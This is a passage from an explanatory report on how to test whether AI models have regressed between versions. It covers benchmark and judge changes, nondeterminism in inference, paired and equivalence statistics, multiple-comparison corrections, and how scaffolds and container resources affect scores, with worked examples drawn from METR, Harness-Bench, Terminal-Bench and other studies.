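METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon hardly changed, and for o3 on the new tasks. On the old tasks, however, the switch to Inspect took 16 minutes off o3's horizon and cut GPT-4o's by about a third, as much as switching to the new tasks did in Vivaria. Both models scored significantly higher on the old tasks in Vivaria, and METR suspects that the scaffold used there suited them better. The table makes it possible to tell whether the software mattered, but with intervals as wide as 49 to 171 minutes for o3, it can't divide the change precisely between software and tasks.

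METR reports on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious successes.

Five weeks after the release, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. The software that fitted the curve included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. METR (2026) explains in a note of March 20 that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR had kept the results of its old runs, so it didn't need new ones. But the estimates from before and after the correction are both labeled 1.1, whereas under the Inspect Evals rules a change of that size would have raised N. METR's page lists the correction with its date, so a reader who quotes a version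 1.1 figure should also give the date the figure was published. The run record should also include the analysis code.

Other people can use stored results in the same way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

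The new baseline did not last long. METR (2026) reported in February that the best models could already do almost all of the expanded suite, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluator who follows the best models should expect to need a new baseline about once a year.

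### Models that disappear or change

METR's revision also had a deadline. OpenAI was about to retire two of the models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, so METR ran them on the new tasks before then, using the old software. Once a company withdraws a model that exists only on its servers, nobody can go back and test it on new tasks. Evaluators who expect to change a task should therefore look up the retirement dates of their older models first.

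A model can also change while its name stays the same. The company may alter the software that serves it, the system prompt, or the weights. MTEB's maintainers acknowledge that they have to trust companies to keep serving the same version through their APIs. A team can check for changes by sending the same small set of prompts to a model snapshot every week and comparing the answers statistically, much as the CESM developers compare new runs with their reference ensemble. This can reveal a change, but it can't restore the earlier behaviour.

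Downloadable weights largely solve this problem, provided that someone keeps the right file. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks of how well chatbots support people with mental-health problems. For MentalBench, they ran three open models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models behaved differently from those in the original study, and some average scores differed by more than a point. Sprigler and colleagues asked the original researchers where their models had come from but received no reply. Different files can share an open model's name, so the record should include the exact revision or a hash of the weights.

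Reproduction worked well when every part was still available. Rerunning MentalBench with its original judge (GPT-4o) and the same models under test gave scores nearly identical to the published ones. On CounselBench, another of the benchmarks, most scores differed from the original by less than 0.05.

### When the judge changes

A judge model assigns scores, so changing the judge can alter every score at once. Lushtaku and colleagues note that three widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and m-Arena-Hard, have used as their judge GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring.

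The MentalChat16K benchmark originally used judges that their developers have since withdrawn. Sprigler and colleagues gave the same stored responses to newer judges, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure, with the largest drops in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding. Safety scores changed less. Someone who replaced the judge between two model versions could easily have reported that the new chatbot was less empathetic than the old one.

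Some replacement models "think" before they answer, which used up so much of the token limit that their answers came out incomplete or empty. The researchers had to raise the limit, so the new runs differed from the old ones in both the models and the token limit.

Other results from Sprigler and colleagues suggest that adding a constant to every score would not correct for a stricter judge. On a ten-point scale for overall quality, switching the judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the open model Llama 3.3 lowered GPT-4o's average from 9.17 to 8.93 but raised a small DeepSeek model's from 4.40 to 7.61.

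Rankings change less than scores do when the judge changes. When Sprigler and colleagues used different judges, the best and worst models mostly kept their places, and only models of similar quality changed order. Rankings are therefore more useful for choosing between a strong model and a weak one than for comparing successive versions of the same model, which are often close in quality.

A team can keep its own copy of an open-weight judge, so a provider can't retire it. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, the best open judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with human preferences as often as Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash did, at about half the cost. Agreement was low for both, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the researchers reached only 0.2 when they graded answers by hand. Switching to an open judge also causes a one-time break in comparability. JudgeArena uses its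 own grading prompt by default, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the published leaderboards.

The best time to replace a judge is while the old one still works, because both can then grade the same stored answers, preferably including some that people have graded. The team can then see which kinds of answer the two judges grade differently. Once the old judge is unavailable, the team can compare the new judge's grades only with those the old one has already given.

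### What stored transcripts can replace

A team that keeps its transcripts can change the parser, the judge or the analysis without rerunning the tested model. JudgeArena comes with stored answers from some older models, including a preview version of GPT-4, so new judges can still grade that version's answers after OpenAI has withdrawn it.

Stored results are enough to recalculate an old model's horizon without the 15 tasks that METR's revision removed, or with new human times for the 13 tasks where only the time changed. The 73 added tasks and the 40 with new definitions require new attempts. At METR's current rate of six attempts per task, that comes to nearly 700 attempts per model, about half of a full evaluation. METR couldn't reuse stored results as fully as this would allow, because it changed its software at the same time.

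A longer time limit is an intermediate case. If GPT-4o finished an MLE-bench attempt before the old limit, extra time would not have changed the result, unless the prompt stated the limit and the model planned around it. So the team could re-run only the attempts that ran out of time. It should resume them from a saved state if possible, because a fresh start gives the old model a second chance that its other failed attempts didn't get.

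Stored answers are of little use once a prompt or tool changes. Each of an agent's actions depends on what it saw in earlier steps, so if a repaired tool returns something different at step three, the rest of the stored transcript no longer shows what the agent would do. And if the team adds 50 new harmful requests to the refusal task, it can't tell from stored answers whether a retired model snapshot would have refused them.

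## Telling a real change in a model from noise

Suppose a team runs its refusal task twice on the same model snapshot, keeping every part of the task fixed. The model fails to refuse 4.0% of the requests the first time and 4.8% the second. Neither figure is wrong, because each run is one draw from a distribution of scores. Premise 2 requires a trusted reference result, which was a list of three temperatures for the heat-flow program and is this distribution for a model.

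An agent's score can vary widely between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in repairing open-source software. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times per combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A developer who runs an old and a new version once each could easily report a 3-point improvement that doesn't exist.

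### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each token influences the later ones, so one different pick can lead to a different answer.

In one SWE-bench task, Qwen3-32B had to change a class in the web framework Django. Two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

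Tools add more variation. A command may finish just before its time limit in one attempt and time out in the next, which gives the agent different text to work from. Bjarnason and colleagues list tool execution and timing as likely causes of variation but did not measure how much they contribute.

A judge model can also grade the same answer differently on a second pass, but this seems to be a smaller source of noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested how well a set of questions could detect changes in two small models' behavior. When the judge labeled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Grading accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models under test. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using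 a better judge.

However, a consistent judge can still be wrong. If it scores both models too low by the same amount, its bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The phrase-matching scorer in the refusal task was perfectly consistent, but its bias did not cancel because it made errors only on the new snapshot's wording.

The last source of variation is the choice of test items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions of the same kind might reverse their order. Wang calls this data noise. Repeating a run reveals only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question.

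### Different answers at temperature zero

The two Django attempts ran at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Nothing should have been random.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to other people's requests. A server saves time by processing requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines on its graphics processors (GPUs), called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. As in a climate model, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. That is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. The server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same batch again, but a user can't control what others send.

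The lab asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

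Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, or 42 seconds after one of them was improved. Later work found that the slowdown could be larger. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a shared server on which a single request for deterministic output cut total throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system keeps the fast kernels and pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays fixed while the answers are generated. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than with the batch-invariant approach.

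CoRun guarantees identical output only on the same hardware, with the same software, number format and division of work among GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that even at temperature zero, models' accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The variation was largest in models that reason at length before answering, and storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduced it.

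Deterministic output is useful for regression testing a harness because, if the same model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, any difference must come from the harness. Determinism helps much less when comparing two models. The new model has different weights, so its answers will differ anyway, and rerunning either model repeats the same score instead of providing another sample.

Another drawback of setting the temperature to zero is that it changes the model being measured. In one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold.

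Even if a temperature of zero removed the prediction noise, it could add data noise in its place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, chances above half become 100% and those below half become 0. The total variance for one answer per question stays the same, but all of it comes from the choice of questions, so rerunning the same questions can't reduce it. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the lower setting is itself of interest.

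### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Suppose a team gives 500 harmful requests to an old and a new model. In this invented example, the old model fails to refuse 20 of them and the new one 32:

| | New model refuses | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 460 | 20 | 480 |
| Old model fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 468 | 32 | 500 |

The failure rate has risen by 2.4 percentage points, from 4.0% to 6.4%. To judge whether that could be due to chance, the team needs the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if it repeated the test with new prompts and answers.

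The simplest method treats the two scores as independent. For a failure rate p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the unpaired standard error of the difference is

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²)

The standard error here is 1.40 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rise, from about −0.3 to 5.1 points. The interval includes zero, so by this method the rise could be due to chance.

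But both models received the same prompts, and 12 prompts defeated both of them. The paired method uses this. For each prompt, the team subtracts the old result from the new one, which gives +1 for the 20 prompts that only the new model failed, −1 for the 8 that only the old one failed, and 0 for the other 472. The standard error is then

SE(paired) = SD(differences) / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the 500 differences. It comes to 1.05 points, and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.5. The rise is now statistically significant, although it may be very small.

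The paired interval is narrower because some prompts are harder than others for both models, and subtracting their scores prompt by prompt removes that shared difficulty. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. If the models were equally safe, each of the 28 prompts on which they differed would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time.

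Abbas and colleagues implemented both methods for Inspect Evals. The paired method needs the result for each prompt, so if a developer publishes only total scores, outsiders can use only the weaker test. It is therefore more useful to store the old model's result for every prompt than to store only its total score.

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Fifty requests, each reworded ten times, would give the team much less information than 500 separate requests. Miller recommends a correction for clusters of related prompts. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction made the standard error three times as large. The formulas are also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this kind of error bar with fewer than a few hundred items, where it tends to be too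 narrow.

### Showing that nothing has changed

Suppose the team had used only 100 prompts, and the old model failed 4, the new one failed 6, and both failed 2 of the same prompts. The paired interval for the change in failure rate would run from about −2.8 to 6.8 points, and the real uncertainty is probably greater. The team could correctly report "no significant difference", but it wouldn't have shown that the models are equally safe, because a rise of nearly 7 points would also fit the data. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference could make that result more likely by running a smaller test.

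In Kaplan's study, one model refused 87% of harmful requests before extra training on correct medical advice and 79% afterward. The test used only 35 requests, so this 8-point fall was within the noise. Depending on the comparison, the smallest change the test could detect 80% of the time was between 11 and 23 points. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so Kaplan would have needed about 560 requests to detect a change of 5 points instead of 20.

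A team that wants to show sameness needs an equivalence test, which has three steps:

1. Before the run, choose a margin, which is the largest change that would not matter.
2. Compute the 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level. In the example with 500 prompts, it runs from about 0.7 to 4.1 points. The two models are therefore equivalent at a margin of 5 points, but the test can't establish equivalence at a margin of 3 points.

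The rise was also statistically significant, which is consistent with the first result because a change can be real and still smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, found this for four models. Paired tests detected a difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

A margin of 10 points would be far too wide for the refusal task, because a model whose failure rate tripled from 4% to 12% could pass. The margin should depend on how much harm the extra failures would do. The team also has to choose it before seeing the results, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before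 running the tests. The later study of behavior changes used 5 percentage points as a reference but did not formally fix it in advance, so its findings of "no change" are somewhat weaker.

Narrower margins require many more prompts. Suppose two models are equally safe and differ on about the same share of prompts as in the example. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, a team needs roughly 530 prompts with a 3-point margin and about 4,800 with a 1-point margin. A team that cares only about a rise in failures can drop the half of the test that rules out a fall, and needs somewhat fewer prompts.

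A finding that two models are equivalent also holds only under the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models could reason before answering, they scored within 5 points of each other on questions about self-interest. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than the other.

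### Forty tests at once

Developers rarely run just one safety test. If a new model is no different from the old one, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 40 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. On average there will be two. Kaplan's study happens to show this. It compared 40 versions and configurations of its models with themselves on the self-interest questions, and two of the 40 intervals excluded zero.

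Tests of the same two models are rarely independent, so the true chance of at least one false alarm is usually below 87%. The average number of false alarms is still two, but they are more likely to occur together.

The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 results needs a probability of 0.125% or less to count as a finding. The false-discovery-rate correction that E3SM's developers use is less strict when several results are unusual at once. Under either correction, the rise from 20 failures to 32, which has a probability of 3.6%, would not count as a finding if it were the most unusual of the 40 results. The team could treat it as a reason to run a new test on fresh prompts, with that one comparison chosen in advance.

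Rankings have the same problem, since a table of six models allows 15 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. In a reanalysis of a public model comparison using *evalci* (2026), a software library for such corrections, a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after the correction.

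A correction makes the threshold stricter, which means fewer false alarms but more missed regressions. In safety tests, a missed regression may be much worse than an afternoon spent on a false alarm. A team could reasonably use a lenient threshold to decide what to investigate and a strict one to decide what to announce.

### Failures too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a test. The formula for the standard error gives zero, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 1%, so a perfect result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests would fail on about 10,000 of them.

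After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, a team needs some 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty prompts with ten answers each make 300 trials, but if the model's failures depend on the kind of request, the team has effectively sampled only 30 requests. The upper limit on the share of requests that make the model fail is then closer to 10%.

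Comparing two low failure rates is harder still. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1% in the old model to 0.2% in the new one, both models will often pass every prompt in a set of 300. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an unpaired test would need over 23,000 prompts for each model.

### More runs or more prompts

A team with money for extra attempts can repeat the same prompts or write new ones. Suppose two models each fail 4% of the time, but one has a 4% chance of failing on each prompt, while the other always fails on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. Repeating the same prompts improves the estimate of the first model's failure rate but adds no information about the second, because its results are the same on every run.

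Real models are somewhere in between. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Miller to decide how many answers, K, to collect for each item:

E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x)

The prediction noise is E[σ²]/K, where σ² is the variance of the scores for one item, E[σ²] is its average over all items, and K is the number of answers averaged per item. The data noise is Var(x), the variance of the items' true average scores. Once the prediction noise is much smaller than the data noise, further repeats hardly help.

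Abbas and colleagues estimate both quantities by running a model ten times on 100 randomly chosen items. Strictly, to estimate Var(x), the team should subtract a tenth of E[σ²] from the observed variance of the ten-run averages. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, E[σ²] is 1/6 and Var(x) is 1/12. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

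The rule applies to one model's score, but comparing two similar models usually justifies more repeats. Suppose two models both fit Miller's example, and their chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.9. Most of the data noise cancels in the difference, leaving a variance of 1/60. Prediction noise remains because the two models' answers are sampled independently. With six answers per question from each model, its variance is 1/18, more than three times as large. It takes 20 answers per question to bring it down to 1/60.

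Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part in paired comparisons. The gains from pairing and averaging can be large, as on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
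| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

If adding a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one, new prompts are always at least as good as repeats, because each one reduces both kinds of noise. New prompts are also essential for finding rare weaknesses. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or hard to write, or when the team cares only about the prompts it already has.

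Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks. They therefore apply to improvement on the benchmark's 500 tasks, and would understate the uncertainty about improvement in software repair generally.

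### Compared with a climate ensemble

Much of the climate modelers' method carries over to language models, including comparing a model with itself and making changes of known size. Kaplan did both. Kaplan measured the noise by having each version answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. To make changes of known size, Kaplan trained versions on medical advice with increasing shares of harmful answers. With reasoning switched off, the self-interest results moved by about 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful and by 15 when half of it was.

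Unlike an evaluation, a climate ensemble has no data noise of this kind, because every member simulates the same planet. Adding members therefore steadily improves the estimate of how the climate model normally behaves. Repeating an evaluation improves the estimate of how an AI model behaves on those particular tasks, which is enough for some regression tests but not for a general statement about safety.

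Agent tasks also produce less information per run. A one-year CESM run yields 120 averages for the statistical test, while an agent may work for hours and yield only a pass or a fail. To detect a drop in the success rate on one task from 80% to 60%, a team needs about 80 attempts with each model, far more than METR's six per task.

Even with a finer score, a few runs may not show which of two systems is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a continuous scale. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that telling them apart reliably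 would take 39 to 113 runs of each. This was one task, so the numbers will differ for other agent tasks, many of which cost more to repeat.

They also scored the finished programs on flights from a later year, where the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. More runs on the original data could not have revealed this drop.

Finally, agent tasks in a suite differ much more than the members of an ensemble do. If a suite has 30 tasks, from breaking into a server to filling in a spreadsheet, a model may get worse at one and better at another while the average stays the same. Testing each task separately would reveal this, but it would require dozens of attempts per task and a correction for 30 comparisons. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications for coding agents, ran some models three times and others once, and warns that gaps of about 0.01 in its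 grades don't establish a ranking.

On the hardest tasks, an agent may fail every attempt, which makes both sides of the resampling rule zero. The statistics are then the same whether the model is nowhere near succeeding or a broken tool has stopped it, so someone still has to read the logs.

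## When the scaffold and settings are part of what is measured

In a model regression test, premise 3 requires the evaluation code to stay fixed. Fixing the dataset and scorer is hard to object to, but the prompt and scaffold help the model do the task. A prompt can suit one model better than another, and an agent that can't use its scaffold's tools may never finish. Freezing them gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may still favor one model.

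### Three programs, one set of questions

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that it listed LLaMA-65B at 48.8% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The paper by the model's developers had reported 63.4%.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running the same questions through three programs: the MMLU creators' own code, Stanford's HELM, and LM Eval, which the leaderboard used. The prompts differed only slightly. For example, LM Eval left out a line naming the subject and added "Choices:".

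The scoring rules differed more. For example, on a biology question whose answer is C, a model might give the highest probability to the word "Zygote", the next highest to C, and less to the other letters. The original code compares only the four letters, so it marks the model correct. HELM takes the most probable word as the answer, so it marks the model wrong. The version of LM Eval that the leaderboard used compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together, so the wording of the options affected the result.

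| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Eval (leaderboard version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by about 8 points with the original code but loses to it by 4 with LM Eval. The ranking of the two small models also reverses. Adding a constant to every score from one harness would not remove the disagreement, because switching from LM Eval to the original code raises LLaMA-65B by 15 points and lowers Falcon-7B by 10, almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

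The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 points on all eight models that Hugging Face tested, so scoring complete answers is the most likely cause of the gap. A bug may also have contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user blamed the way LM Eval split text into tokens and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

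Any of the three programs could have served in a regression test, since each gives repeatable scores. But two teams that had pinned different programs would have disagreed about which model was better, and neither would have found a fault in its own results. Hugging Face eventually switched to an updated version of LM Eval that matched the original code, and began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

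According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), outside researchers got 65.22% on MMLU where the Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, although both put five worked examples in the prompt. Many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

### Small gaps and two large ones

Prompts seem to matter less for recent models on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each program uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with the model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions. Developers' published scores on this test also match those from independent runs.

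In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) introduced a family of language models that can fill in the words of a text out of order. To compare it with four similar models from other teams, they ran all the models on several tests under one set of conditions. They then checked their scores for the other teams' models against those the teams had published. The median difference across 18 results was about 2 points, and 16 were within 5 points.

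The other two were each about 13 points below the published figure. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, against a published 57.9%. Its developers had picked words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, and had used a separate program to clean up the code before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on the programming test MBPP, against a published 75.9%. Its developers had used 378 problems where Xue and colleagues used 500, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

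A typical gap of 2 points is reassuring for anyone who wants to tell a strong model from a weak one. It is less so for a regression test, where the change from one version to the next may be no larger. Xue and colleagues also ran MBPP with two ways of marking where the code begins and ends. Their smallest model, at two stages of its training, got these scores:

| | After 50 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens | Gain |
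|---|---|---|---|
| The test's usual markers | 22.6% | 23.2% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary Python code markers | 23.8% | 29.4% | 5.6 |

A developer who had frozen the usual markers would have concluded that doubling the training barely improved this skill, but with the other markers it looks like a clear improvement. These are single results on 500 problems, so the true difference between the gains could be much smaller than 5 points. Still, the example shows that subtracting one score from another does not necessarily remove the effect of a fixed prompt.

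Some models work properly only when they are called in a particular way, such as with the prefixes that the BGE models needed in MTEB. Chung and colleagues also list models that expect a different prompt for each type of task, one that takes a parameter to load extra weights for the task, and another that processes texts in two stages. Calling them all in the same way would run some of them incorrectly, so MTEB holds the data and the scoring fixed and calls each model as its reference implementation specifies.

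### The same model in seven scaffolds

An agent's scaffold gives it far more than a prompt, so more can go wrong. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds, which it calls "harnesses", including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each combination attempted the same 274 general work tasks, such as reviewing expenses against a company policy, and started with the same files. The scoring rules were also the same for every combination and gave partial credit for the parts it completed.

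For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. No scaffold was best for every model, and comparisons between models often depended on the scaffold:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
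| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.8 | 66.2 | 60.9 |

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the scaffold. GLM-5.3 scores 2.4 points higher than the cheaper model in its family in Claude Code, but 5.4 points lower in Nanobot. Kimi-K3 scores about 5 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, but 3 points higher in OpenCode.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination on each task only once, so some of the variation between scaffolds is noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between identical runs of coding agents. If the same held here, seven runs of a model in a single scaffold would typically spread over about 4 points. The smallest gaps in Harness-Bench are therefore barely larger than noise alone would typically produce, though the gap for Qwen is too large for noise to explain.

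Part of that gap comes from Qwen calling tools that Goose doesn't have. In the logs of 261 attempts, Yao and colleagues found 69 such calls, 68 of which were requests to read a file with a "read" command. Agents in Goose are supposed to read text files through the command line. Other models worked this out, but Qwen often didn't. Its low score is therefore a fair measure of how it does in Goose, but not a good measure of whether it can do office work.

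In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found similar patterns in 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. They also built a general-purpose scaffold and compared it with ones designed for particular benchmarks. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

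A scaffold's instructions can also contradict the task's. In one benchmark, the task instructions required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's instructions required them to return an answer and mark it as false. Models trying to abstain sometimes submitted an explanation, which the scorer counted as wrong.

### Memory, time and the machine

Even when the model, tasks and scaffold are fixed, the computer can affect the result. Each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark consists of an instruction, a container and a test script (Epoch AI, *Terminal-Bench*). Version 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company followed these recommendations and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard.

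Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it used more than the recommended amount of resources, while the leaderboard's provider allowed brief excesses. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six settings, ranging from the strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 percentage points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were now helping agents solve tasks, for example by letting them install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

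A fixed limit can affect two models differently. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing the usual data-analysis packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. A new model that installs the packages will seem worse at statistics than a predecessor that didn't.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to memory. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points.

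Terminal-Bench (2026) also reported, in the notes to a May update, that eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose limits that should not affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. Terminal-Bench now requires everyone to rerun their models after a change in resources, much as Inspect Evals does after a rise in N. Yet some settings still affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its limit on output length, and the maintainers say that turning on a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped.

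### Splitting a 26-point rise

A small invented example shows what a frozen scaffold measures. A company tests an old and a new model on a set of hacking tasks, each in an old and a new scaffold:

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 40% | 45% | 5 |
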